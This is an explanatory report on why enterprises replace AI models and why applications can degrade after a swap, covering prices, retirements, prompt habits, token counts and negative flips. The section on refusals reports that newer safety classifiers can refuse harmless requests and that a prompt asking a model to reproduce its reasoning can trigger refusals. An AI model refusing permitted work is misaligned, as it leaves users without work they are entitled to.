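The survey most easily confused with VentureBeat's is Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), which also has a headline figure of 70%. Cleanlab, which sells software for catching errors in AI output, collected its data in August 2025. The results cover only the 95 of 1,837 respondents who had AI agents in production. In regulated industries, 70% of enterprises changed their "AI agent stack" at least every three months, compared with 41% in other industries. This figure measures how often companies make changes rather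 than how long a change takes, which is what VentureBeat measured.

The stack includes frameworks and infrastructure as well as models. One respondent had moved from LangChain, a framework for building agents, to Microsoft's Azure cloud in two months and was then thinking of moving back. They could have done this without changing models. Cleanlab also describes the same result as the share of enterprises that "rebuild" their stack in one place and "update" it in another. A rebuild sounds like weeks of work, but an update could be a new version of one software library, so the figure is weak evidence of effort.

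Cleanlab's figures have a large margin of error. If the 95 respondents were split evenly between regulated and unregulated enterprises, the 95% interval for the 29-point gap between the two groups would run from about 10 to 48 points. The gap is probably real, at least among enterprises like those surveyed, but its size is very uncertain.

Cleanlab's result is compatible with slow swaps, though a company that replaced its model every three months and needed a month each time would spend a third of the year on swaps. Marshall similarly notes that companies wanting to keep up with the best model have to repeat weeks of work every few months, when a new one arrives.

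Other surveys count the models that a company has in use. F5's found an average of seven per organisation. International Business Times also cites a survey of 1,300 professionals by LangChain, the company behind the framework, in which using several models was the norm. Datadog's usage records show that more than 70% of organisations used at least three. All three companies sell products that are more useful to a business with many models, but the surveys' agreement with Datadog's records makes it believable that using several models is common.

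A company could end up using seven models by building each new application on the best model available at the time and never changing the model in its older applications. It would keep adding models without replacing any, which would fit Datadog's finding that organisations add models faster than they retire them.

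## Why do companies replace a model that works?

Keeping a working model takes no engineering time, so a company needs a reason to replace it. VentureBeat did not ask respondents for their reasons, but providers' prices, release notes and retirement schedules from 2026 suggest some possible ones. A company may choose to switch because another model is cheaper or more capable, or it may have to switch because the provider has withdrawn its current model or is about to.

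### A lower price

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That is 20% less than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which costs $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, Forlini (2026) describes the cut as part of an industry price war. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Sol, at $2 and $10, as a cheaper alternative to GPT-6 Astra.

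Whether a 20% cut justifies weeks of work depends mainly on how much an application uses the model. Suppose one sends Fable 5.1 2 billion input tokens a month and receives 400 million output tokens. (The usage and wages in this example are invented.) The monthly bills are:

- Fable 5.1: 2,000 × $10 + 400 × $50 = $40,000
- Fable 5.2: 2,000 × $8 + 400 × $40 = $32,000

The swap saves $8,000 a month. If it takes two engineers four weeks, at $4,000 a week each, it costs $32,000 and pays for itself after four months of use. By then another model may be out. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's newest Fable model for only ten weeks.

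An application with a tenth of the usage would need 40 months to recover the same cost, and one with ten times the usage would need 12 days. Heavy users therefore have a much stronger reason to switch to a cheaper model. This is consistent with traffic shifting quickly on Vercel's gateway while 53% of VentureBeat's respondents reported no swap. The amount of work matters just as much. Anthropic calls this upgrade "mostly drop-in", and if one engineer could finish it in two days, the savings would cover the $1,600 in wages within a week.

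Caching weakens the case for replacing the model. Cached input costs $0.25 per million tokens on Fable 5.1 and $0.20 on Fable 5.2. If 90% of the input came from the cache, the bill on Fable 5.1 would be about $22,450 and switching would save about $4,490. The swap would then take seven months to pay for itself.

A low price can also be temporary. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on 10 November at $2 and $10, then doubled both prices on 1 December. A company that started switching to it on launch day and needed a month would have missed the discount.

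Some companies, such as Adobe, keep their main model but cut their bills by using a cheaper model to select the background material that the main model reads. Suppose a request comes with 50,000 tokens of background, of which 5,000 are relevant. Reading all of it with Fable 5.2 would cost 40 cents. Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens, could read it for half a cent and pass on the relevant part, which Fable 5.2 would read for 4 cents. The total would be 4.5 cents, plus a little for Haiku's output.

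This works best when the background changes with every request. If it stays the same, Fable 5.2 can read all 50,000 tokens from its cache for 1 cent. Adding a second model also gives the company another model to replace later.

### Cost per token and cost per task

The payback example assumes that the new model uses as many tokens as the old one to do the same work. If Fable 5.2 wrote 600 million output tokens a month instead of 400 million, the bill would return to $40,000 and the swap would never pay for itself.

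Differences of this size do occur. In July 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on its test of office work, in which models produce documents such as spreadsheets and presentations from large collections of files. Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, which The Decoder lists at $5 and $25. But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 cost more to run, at an average of $10.57 per task.

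Its 120,000 output tokens per task account for only $1.80 of that. Nearly all of the other $8.77 must have gone on input. Kimi K3 took 83 turns to finish an average task, and each turn meant paying again for the conversation so far, even if much of it was cached. Kimi K3 cost more but did better work, scoring 1,543 to Opus 4.8's 1,347. Still, a company that chose it for its low token price would have paid more than it expected.

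Upgrades can have the same effect. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it cut the price of cached input by 75% and left its other prices unchanged. The cost per task at maximum reasoning effort still rose 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76, because the new model generated about 1.7 times as many output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Without the price cut, the cost would have been about $5.16.

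Fable 5.2 repeated the pattern on a later version of the same index, whose costs are not comparable with those in September. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud and AI spending, compares Artificial Analysis's figures for the two models at maximum effort. The cost per task rose from $12.99 to $26.54 even though every token price had fallen by 20%. Few applications need maximum effort, however, and the lower settings are far cheaper:

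| Model and effort | Score on the index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, maximum | 65 | $26.54 |
| Fable 5.2, extra high | 62 | $14.83 |
| Fable 5.2, high (the default) | 62 | $9.08 |
| Fable 5.2, medium | 56 | $3.80 |
| Fable 5.2, low | 54 | $3.10 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 59 | $10.04 |

A model with a higher token price can still cost less per task. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, but at high effort it scored better than Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and cost less per task. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports a wider cost gap on a coding test, where the two models scored nearly the same at those settings but Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task and Opus 5.5 cost $12.82. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 and did worse than at extra high effort.

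A price list is therefore a poor guide to how much a company would save by replacing a model. The harness also affects the cost of a task, so the company has to measure the cost per finished task in its own application, with the settings it intends to use.

### A more capable model

Companies that want the most capable model rarely have to wait long for a new one. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between 5 February and 22 September 2026, one every eight weeks on average. (These dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, where the earliest possible retirement date for a new model is one year after its release.) Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May and three more versions, up to 3.8 Flash, by 2 September. In July, Artificial Analysis counted four launches of leading models, each from a different developer, in eight days.

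The gains can be large even from one version to the next. In Anthropic's own comparison of Fable 5.1 and 5.2, released ten weeks apart, the share of coding patches good enough to merge into a real open-source project rose from 32% to 49%. The score on a test of business workflows rose from 31% to 51%, and the score on a test of operating a computer rose from an already high 84% to 89%.

How much of this reaches customers depends on what the application does. A company whose coding agent fails at half of its tasks has a lot to gain from a better model. If Eva, the insurance chatbot, already interprets 97% of inquiries correctly, even a perfect model could improve that figure by only three percentage points. Vercel engineer Joe Haddad told Anthropic that Fable 5.2 had let his team finish projects in a few days that had dragged on for weeks with other models. Franzen notes that Anthropic selected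 this testimonial for the launch. The testimonial is also about the team's own projects and doesn't show what would happen if a company put the model into an existing production system.

Waiting can be the better choice. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June at twice the token price of Opus 4.8, and The Decoder put the improvement at 5.7% on Artificial Analysis's general index. Just over six weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 5, which beat Fable 5 by 146 points on the office-work test and cost 20% less per task, according to The Decoder. A company that spent those six weeks moving to Fable 5 would have finished just as a cheaper model with a higher score on that test came out.

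Some developers appear to have stopped seeking the newest and strongest models, a trend that is the subject of The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*. Anthropic itself recommends starting with Opus 5.5, rather than Fable 5.2, for most everyday coding and knowledge work. Tetrate is a start-up whose software chooses a model for each request. Its co-founder, Varun Talwar, said at an event Marshall covered that some customers no longer care which model they get. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had to replace GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, asked whether OpenAI would recommend another option "in the same cost segment".

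These are anecdotes, and two come from companies with something to sell. But they are consistent with Ramp's August figures, in which Fable 5 made up a small share of spending on Anthropic's models. If many companies are content with a cheaper model that is good enough, greater ability is a weaker reason to replace a model than the pace of releases suggests.

### Retirement

A company that is happy with its model still has to replace it when the provider retires it, because requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones. It retired eight between late October 2025 and August 2026, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4.1, so some of the companies in VentureBeat's survey probably had to switch.

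Anthropic promises at least 60 days' warning before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants. It may give as little as two weeks for previews, and advises companies not to use them for critical work unless they can move quickly. The table shows recent cases from Anthropic's and OpenAI's schedules, Google's log and Releasebot's copy of Google's later announcements.

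| Model | Notice given | Last day or change | Days of notice | Requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | Fail |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | Fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 | Fail |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 | Fail |
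| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although neither looks like a specialised variant. Datadog found that GPT-4o was the most common model in its customers' requests in March, so retiring it could force many swaps. OpenAI's suggested replacement is GPT-6 Luna, which is two generations newer.

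Companies that fine-tuned GPT-4o are in a harder position, because their versions shut down along with the original. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o shuts down. In some cases, OpenAI may sell customers dedicated capacity to keep an old model running.

Sixty days is enough for most of the swaps in VentureBeat's survey if the company starts at once. Of those who swapped models, 36% needed more than a month, which is at least half of that time. Companies can also lose time finding out which of their applications are affected. Anthropic emails customers who use the model directly, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Someone who built a workflow with another company's software may not know which model it uses. Make, an automation platform, warned its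 customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after 15 June 2026 unless they chose another model.

A reseller can also drop a model before its maker does. Anthropic has said it will not retire Claude Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, but T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gives 30 November 2026 as the model's last day on T-Systems' service. T-Systems dropped Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same day and suggested moving to Gemini 4 Argon. One day later, Google announced that its own developer service would send requests for Argon to Carbon.

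When Google reroutes requests to a new model, the application keeps running, but on a model the company may not have tested. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only eight weeks old when Google began sending its requests to 3.8 Flash. With Argon, Google says that existing integrations will keep working, but warns that Carbon can use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks, which makes requests slower and more expensive. The move from Gemini 2.5 Pro is riskier, because 3.8 Flash no longer accepts some of the old model's settings and checks tool calls differently. On 18 September, Google was still describing the 2.5 models as "not deprecated". Google also says that requests to a retired model on its cloud platform typically return an error instead of being rerouted.

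Retirement also complicates the payback example. A company using Fable 5.1 will eventually have to replace it, so it might count an early swap as work it would have done anyway. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.1 until at least 1 September 2027 and Fable 5.2 until at least 9 November 2027. Going by those minimum dates, switching to Fable 5.2 now would postpone the next compulsory swap by only about ten weeks.

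### Sudden loss of access

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic had to switch off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after launching them. That afternoon, it had received a US government order suspending access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that it could be sure of complying only by disabling the models for every customer. The company understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the action disproportionate.

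*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government later lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July. The interruption lasted 19 days. A company that needed three weeks to adapt its application to another model would have finished after Fable 5 was available again.

Public accounts of what customers did in the meantime are hard to find. The disruption to production systems was probably limited, because few companies could have moved an important application to a three-day-old model. Those that had could return to Opus 4.8 or another Claude model, since the order affected only the two new ones. They would still have had recent prompts and tools for the old model. The same order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would have done far more damage, because they would have had to switch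 without notice and many would no longer have had a working older version to go back to.

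## Why can an application get worse when only its model changes?

After a swap, the new model receives the prompts, tools and settings that engineers worked out for the old one, and it may respond to them differently. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, said in an interview that Marshall quotes that a new model "just maybe acts differently". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe many such differences in their guides for customers changing models. The guides are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does, and VentureBeat did not ask its respondents which parts they had to rework.

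The providers' guides differ on how much trouble a new model will cause. Google Cloud says that most applications need few changes to code or prompts when they move to the latest Gemini model, but that the exceptions are hard to predict without testing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, OpenAI told developers not to treat GPT-5.5 as a drop-in replacement for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 and to start again from the smallest prompt that does the job.

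### Prompts that correct the old model's habits

Some older Claude models didn't use their tools often enough, so engineers wrote lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to their standing instructions, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that such lines may now make them use a tool too often. It recommends a plain "Use this tool when..." instead.

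Suppose Eva's prompt included an instruction, in capitals, to call `get_quote` whenever a customer mentions a price. The old model followed it only about half the time, which produced roughly the behavior Acme wanted. A model that follows the instruction more reliably might start a quote and request the car's mileage when a customer only wants to know why their premium went up.

Formatting rules can overcorrect in the same way. Earlier Claude models used too many bullet points and too much bold type in chat, and many prompts still contain rules against both. Claude Fable 5.1 tends to do the opposite, so Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* tells developers to remove those rules or replace them with a rule for when formatting is appropriate. Some earlier models also gave so many progress reports that engineers told them to "hold all findings for the final response". Fable 5.1 already gives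 fewer reports, so if that instruction stays in the prompt, users may see an agent go quiet for minutes at a time.

An instruction can also stop working. Fable 5.1 usually follows a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", but when Anthropic tested such a line on Fable 5.2, the model still reasoned at medium effort and above.

Many agents also load skills, which are instruction files for particular kinds of task. Skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can make its output worse, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to such files than its predecessors, and that unclear or conflicting guidance in them may cause it to pause and leave work unfinished. Contradictory instructions that had no effect on the old model can therefore cause failures when a new one replaces it.

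The prompt may also lack an instruction that the old model never needed. OpenAI says that developers of customer-facing applications may have to ask GPT-5.5 explicitly for warmth, personality and a particular format. If the old model was friendly by default, the developers would not have thought to ask for friendliness in the prompt.

### Output that the code can't read

An application receives a model's response as a list of blocks, each with a type, such as text or a tool call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not reason unless the request turned reasoning on, so an engineer could get the reply with `content[0].text`, the text of the first block. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasons by default, and its response can start with a block of reasoning, which moves the reply to the second block. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says that code like this then breaks.

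The fix is small, because the code can select blocks by type instead of position. But engineers have to make it everywhere the application reads a response. The same default changed between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to Anthropic's migration guide.

Other format changes cause no error. When Sonnet 5.5 writes more than a sentence or two between tool calls, it puts the note in a reasoning block, which is empty unless the application has asked to see its contents. Sonnet 5 returned the same note as ordinary text. An application that showed these notes as progress updates keeps running but no longer shows them.

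Different models can write the same tool call with slightly different characters. The values in a call arrive as JSON, a standard data format that allows some characters to be written in more than one way. Anthropic warns that newer models may write them differently from Sonnet 4.5 and earlier. If a customer drives a Citroën, one model might write the name as `Citroën` and another as `Citro\u00ebn`. A standard JSON reader treats the two as identical, but custom code that searches the raw text for "Citroën" would miss the second. Claude models from version 4.5 onwards also keep any line break at the end of a text value, which earlier ones dropped. If Acme's price list has an entry for "Tesla", a lookup for "Tesla" plus a line break may find nothing.

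### Different choices about tools

Anthropic reports that at low effort, Fable 5.1 is less likely than Fable 5 to call a search tool and more likely to answer from memory. Suppose Acme kept its policy documents in a searchable database instead of in the prompt. If a driver asked how much they must pay towards a repair, the old model would look up the figure. The new one might give an amount typical of car insurers but wrong for Acme. The reply would look normal, so a test would have to check whether the search took place or compare the amount with the policy.

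Gemini 3 models can also call tools too often. When this happens, Google Cloud advises developers to reduce the amount of reasoning or tell the model that it has a limited number of calls.

Models also differ in how they group their calls. If a request names several things to fetch, Fable 5.1 usually makes all the calls at once. But in coding and computer-use tasks, where the request doesn't spell out what to fetch next, it may make one call per turn. Anthropic says this doesn't affect the quality of the answer but uses more tokens and time. An agent that needs eight files would take eight turns instead of one. At five seconds a turn, that is 40 seconds instead of five, which could exceed a time limit that suited the old model. Fable 5 can also spend many minutes on a single hard request, and Anthropic advises teams to adjust their time limits before they switch.

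The harness has to return tool results in the way the new model requires. With Gemini 3, Google introduced a rule that each tool call must get exactly one result, labelled with the call's name and identifier. When a harness breaks the rule, the model returns an empty response in most cases, according to Google Cloud. There is no error message, so an engineer may take a while to suspect a missing label.

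### Settings that the new model rejects

Claude Sonnet 5.5 returns an error for five kinds of setting that at least some earlier Claude models accepted. One is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Engineers often lowered it to make answers more consistent. Another is prefill, where the application writes the first few words of the reply and the model continues from there. For example, an application could start the reply with an opening brace to get JSON instead of conversational text.

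OpenAI and Google have restricted these settings on some of their newer models too. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature from requests to GPT-6 models unless they have switched reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow them to switch it off. Google Cloud tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove temperature and prefilled replies.

An error of this kind shows up the first time anyone runs the application with the new model, so it is unlikely to reach customers. Finding another way to do the same job is harder. For example, Sonnet 5.5, like Fable 5.2, rejects forced tool calls. Anthropic recommends that developers let the model decide whether to call the tool, state in the prompt when to use it, and turn on a strict mode that makes the values in the call fit the required format. But the model can still answer without calling the tool. If Eva has to call `get_quote` before it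 mentions any price, Acme's engineers would now need code to catch replies that mention a price without that call.

Reasoning budgets are similar. Older Claude models let a developer limit reasoning to, say, 10,000 tokens, while Sonnet 5.5 accepts only an effort level such as medium or high. There is no fixed conversion between the two, so even for this one-line change, Anthropic tells developers to run their evaluations at two or three effort levels and compare the results.

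### Different token counts

Models don't all divide text into tokens in the same way. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 from the same text. Its price per token is a third lower, at $2 per million input tokens instead of $3, but text that filled a million tokens with Sonnet 4.6 now fills about 1.3 million and costs about $2.60, a saving of about 13%. The saving on output is the same, since text that cost $15 now costs about $13.

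A new model can also make an application exceed its length limits. Suppose Acme capped each reply at 1,000 tokens on Sonnet 4.6, where the longest reply took 850. The same reply would take about 1,105 tokens on Sonnet 5, so the service would cut it off. The cap also covers reasoning, which Sonnet 5 does by default and Sonnet 4.6 did not, so the text might end much sooner. Both models can take in a million tokens, but Sonnet 5 reaches that limit with about 23% less text, so a long case file that used to fit into one request may no longer fit.

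Models also differ in how they count or report the tokens in images and documents. An image of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels uses about 2.5 times as many tokens on Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 4.6, so an insurer that asks customers for photographs of dented cars could go well over budget. According to Google Cloud, Gemini 3 Pro and later models report the tokens in a PDF under images instead of documents, so a company that tracks its spending on documents might think it had fallen to zero.

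The bill can change even if the effort level stays the same, because Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Sonnet 5.5. "High" doesn't produce the same amount of reasoning as it did on Sonnet 5.

### Refusals at different points

Anthropic runs software called safety classifiers alongside its models to block dangerous requests. Sonnet 5.5 declines requests in more categories than Sonnet 5, including help with biological harm, hacking and the development of competing AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can also trigger a refusal. An application that upgrades from Sonnet 4.6 becomes subject to real-time checks for hacking for the first time.

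According to Anthropic, when a model refuses a request, the service still marks the request as successful and gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. Code that checks only for errors would treat this as a normal reply and could pass an empty or unfinished message to the customer.

The company's own prompt may be the cause. Engineers have long told models to explain their reasoning before they answer, because this often improved the answers. According to Anthropic, telling Fable 5 to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply can trigger a refusal. Customers could then ask the same questions as before and get refusals because of an instruction in the company's prompt, which they never see.

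Small differences in wording can also matter. With Fable 5.1, the question "Does this program compile without errors?" is more likely to set off a false alarm, so Anthropic suggests asking "Are there any bugs in this program?" instead. A website that teaches programming might send the first question thousands of times a day.

Anthropic can automatically retry some refused requests on another model. When Sonnet 5.5 refuses a request, Anthropic can retry it on Sonnet 5 if the refusal was about hacking or AI development, but not if it was about biology or the model's reasoning. This gets some requests answered, but the application then runs on two models, and its prompts have to work on both.

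### Fine-tuning that doesn't carry over

Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside one particular model. A different model has different numbers, so the adjustments don't fit it. Google Cloud tells customers that they can't move a tuned model from an older Gemini version to a newer one. Customers keep their training examples but have to run the training again, and Google Cloud advises them not to reuse the old training settings.

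Suppose Acme had fine-tuned its old model on 5,000 past claims to label a cracked windscreen "W3", Acme's internal code. A replacement may be much more capable in general but has not been trained on Acme's codes. Acme could fine-tune the new model too, if the provider allows it, or list the codes in the prompt and pay for those tokens with every request.

PayPal had this problem with its commerce agent, which helps shoppers research and buy products. The company moved the agent to a smaller, faster model and fine-tuned it on the company's own examples. Ren Zhang said at the VentureBeat event Marshall covers that accuracy improved, but not enough.

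PayPal later decided to fine-tune less because, Zhang said, the work needs specialists and the company has to repeat it for every new model. PayPal now balances fine-tuning against using unmodified models and how it divides up its computing power, considering cost, speed, accuracy and control.

PayPal's work shows how the prospect of future swaps can change what a company builds, although it was done in internal testing and does not show a working application getting worse after a swap. PayPal changes models often, and fine-tuning would have added work each time. Google Cloud suggests that customers first test the new model without fine-tuning, because it may be good enough as it is. That seems unlikely for Acme's W3 unless the codes go into the prompt.

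### Graders calibrated to the old model

Sometimes a test wrongly indicates that an application has got worse. Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so many companies have a second model, called a judge, mark them. Engineers adjust the judge's instructions until its marks agree with those of human reviewers, but they do this with the old model's replies, so the judge may mark the new model's replies incorrectly.

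Suppose Acme tells its judge to fail any reply that hides the price. The old model always put the price in its first sentence, so nobody had to decide what "hides" meant. The new model explains what the policy covers and then gives the price in a table. The judge might fail hundreds of these replies, even though customers find them clear. It could also pass replies that contain mistakes, if it scores thorough replies higher and the new model writes long ones.

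Google Cloud advises developers to check that automated scores match human judgement, especially when a judge model produces them. It also recommends giving the judge model's instructions to several people working separately. If they reach different verdicts, the instructions are unclear. This is general advice rather than a lesson from a particular model swap, so there is less evidence for this cause than for the others.

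The judge is also a model that a provider will eventually retire. If Acme replaces the judge and Eva's model in the same week, its engineers can't tell which replacement changed the score.

### How the average can rise while cases break

Engineers can fix many of these problems once they know about them, but the average score on an evaluation set may not reveal them. Suppose Acme tests both models on the same 1,000 cases. The old model gets 900 right and the new one gets 920.

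| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new model fixed 70 of 1,000 cases and broke 50, raising accuracy from 90% to 92%. Each of the 50 is a negative flip, a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that flip in this way, here 5%. Of the new model's 80 mistakes, 50 are new to customers.

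The two averages alone don't determine the flip rate. With the same 90% and 92%, the new model might have broken no cases and fixed 20, or broken 80 and fixed 100. If the two models' mistakes were independent, the expected flip rate would be 0.9 × 0.08, or 7.2%. The example assumes that some cases are hard for both models.

Some flips are also due to chance, because a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. If the old model had an even chance of being right on each of 100 borderline cases, a second run would get wrong about 25 that the first got right and fix about 25 others, even without a swap. Some of the 50 could be this kind of noise.

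Users notice new failures because they are used to what worked before. Suppose an insurance broker has 20 questions that come up every month, and Eva could answer 18 of them on average. After the swap, Eva fails on one of those 18 and can probably answer one or both of the other two. But the broker may have stopped asking those two long ago and started phoning Acme instead, so they notice only the new failure. Someone at Acme who looks at the average could truthfully tell VentureBeat that the new model performs better, while a colleague who handles complaints reports that performance dropped.

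The same applies to the software that uses the model's output. Engineers will have found many of the old model's failures and added code to handle them, perhaps by sending those cases to staff. When the new model gets such a case right, nothing improves until somebody removes that code. But if it fails on a case the old model got right, no code catches the error, and the wrong value goes into the next program.

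The problem is worse for an agent that works in several steps. Suppose a task has five steps, each with the success rates in the table, and that mistakes in different steps are independent. The chance of getting all five right rises from 59% (0.9⁵) to 66% (0.92⁵) with the new model. But the chance that both models get all five right is only 44% (0.85⁵). The other tasks that the old model completed now fail, so a flip rate of 5% per step becomes almost 15% (59% − 44%) for the whole task.

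## How large are the differences in controlled tests?

Providers' guides list problems that can follow a model swap, and experiments can measure how large those problems are by changing one part of an application and keeping the rest the same. Some researchers keep the prompt and change the model, while others keep the model and change the harness. They measure accuracy, cost or behavior on test tasks, but not engineering time in a real company, so their results can neither confirm nor refute VentureBeat's figure of 70%.

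### The same prompt on a new model

In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave their GPT-4o prompts for writing code, unchanged, to o3, a stronger OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They also tuned prompts for o3 by having another model rewrite them repeatedly and keeping the versions that scored best. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that each combination of model and prompts solved on five tests.

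| Test | GPT-4o | o3, same prompt | o3, tuned prompt | Llama, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.1 | 92.3 | 98.4 | 68.7 |
| MBPP | 79.8 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 65.6 |
| APPS | 12.0 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 10.0 |
| xCodeEval | 37.0 | 66.0 | 74.5 | 21.4 |
| CodeContests | 5.5 | 48.6 | 58.8 | 20.2 |

Wang and colleagues define the loss as the gap between the old prompt and the best prompt for the new model. By that definition, o3 lost between 3 and 10 points with the old prompt. But a company is more likely to compare the new model with the old one, and o3 scored higher than GPT-4o on four of the five tests with the same prompt. An engineer who saw the HumanEval score rise from 91.1% to 92.3% might think the swap had gone well and never learn that a different prompt could have reached 98.4%.

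When Llama replaced GPT-4o with the same prompt, it scored higher on CodeContests but lower on the other four tests, including a 22-point drop on HumanEval. The best prompt the researchers found for Llama raised its HumanEval score to 79.9%, recovering about half of the loss. The other half presumably occurred because Llama was worse at the task.

These results may overstate how much performance drops when a prompt is reused with a different model. Wang and colleagues write that the GPT-4o prompt can also be viewed as a default prompt, so part of the gap may be the benefit of tuning any prompt. They also appear to have tuned the best prompts on questions from the same tests, which would raise those prompts' scores.

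The rest of the application can reduce the effect of replacing the model. Wang and colleagues also tested MapCoder, a program in which four agents recall similar problems, make a plan, write the code and debug it. When Llama replaced GPT-4o in all four, the HumanEval score fell from 92.7% to 87.6%, a drop of 5 points instead of 22. Replacing only the planner lowered the score by less than a point, or one problem out of 164, and replacing only the debugger lowered it by 4 points.

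The drop was much smaller in one live application. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tripathi, Nema and colleagues describe Tursio, their company's search application, which turns business users' questions into database queries. It calls a model 33 times per question on average. With its original prompts, Tursio passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. With new prompts, it passed all of them on GPT-4.1 too.

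GPT-4-32k had a perfect score partly because the engineers had developed the prompts and tests with it. A new model could only match that score or fall short. But a 2% failure rate was still enough to break Tursio's automated release process, and Tripathi and colleagues list about ten separate problems behind it. For example, GPT-4.1 left out the sorting step for questions about a trend "over time", and it shortened column names so that they no longer matched the database. If each problem needs its own diagnosis and prompt change, fixing a small drop in the score can take a lot of work.

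In other experiments, moving a prompt to another model usually did little harm. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), researchers tuned a prompt for each of 11 models and tried it on the other ten, using 400 questions from ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. On average, switching to another model's tuned prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4%. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers shortened the examples in prompts to suit one model, then tried those prompts on five others. Most still worked, but in one set of runs, the prompt shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B worked on none of the other five.

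The kind of instruction may explain some of this variation. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, which draws on 128,000 labelled examples, reports that instructions about meaning carry over reliably between models, but rules about output structure and provider-specific formatting need adapting. Tursio depends heavily on such rules because its code has to parse the model's output.

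### Cases that break while the average rises

Researchers measured negative flips well before companies began swapping large language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, trace the idea to 2021, when one group studied it in image recognition and another in language models. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou examined how ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time, and in 2024 Echterhoff and colleagues proposed MUSCLE, a method that trains an adapter to reduce flips between versions. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises other work from 2024, which found that the best prompt templates do not carry over even between models of the same family.

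Recent tests show how much one upgrade can differ from another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. A grade counted as correct if it matched the human grade. The researchers kept the prompt the same and changed the model's version. The flip rates below combine question sets from 2019 and 2020.

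| Change of model | Correct, 2019 set | Correct, 2020 set | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 56% to 36% | 60% to 39% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58% to 43% | 59% to 49% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% to 36% | 24% to 41% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 47% to 54% | 59% to 62% | 5.7% |
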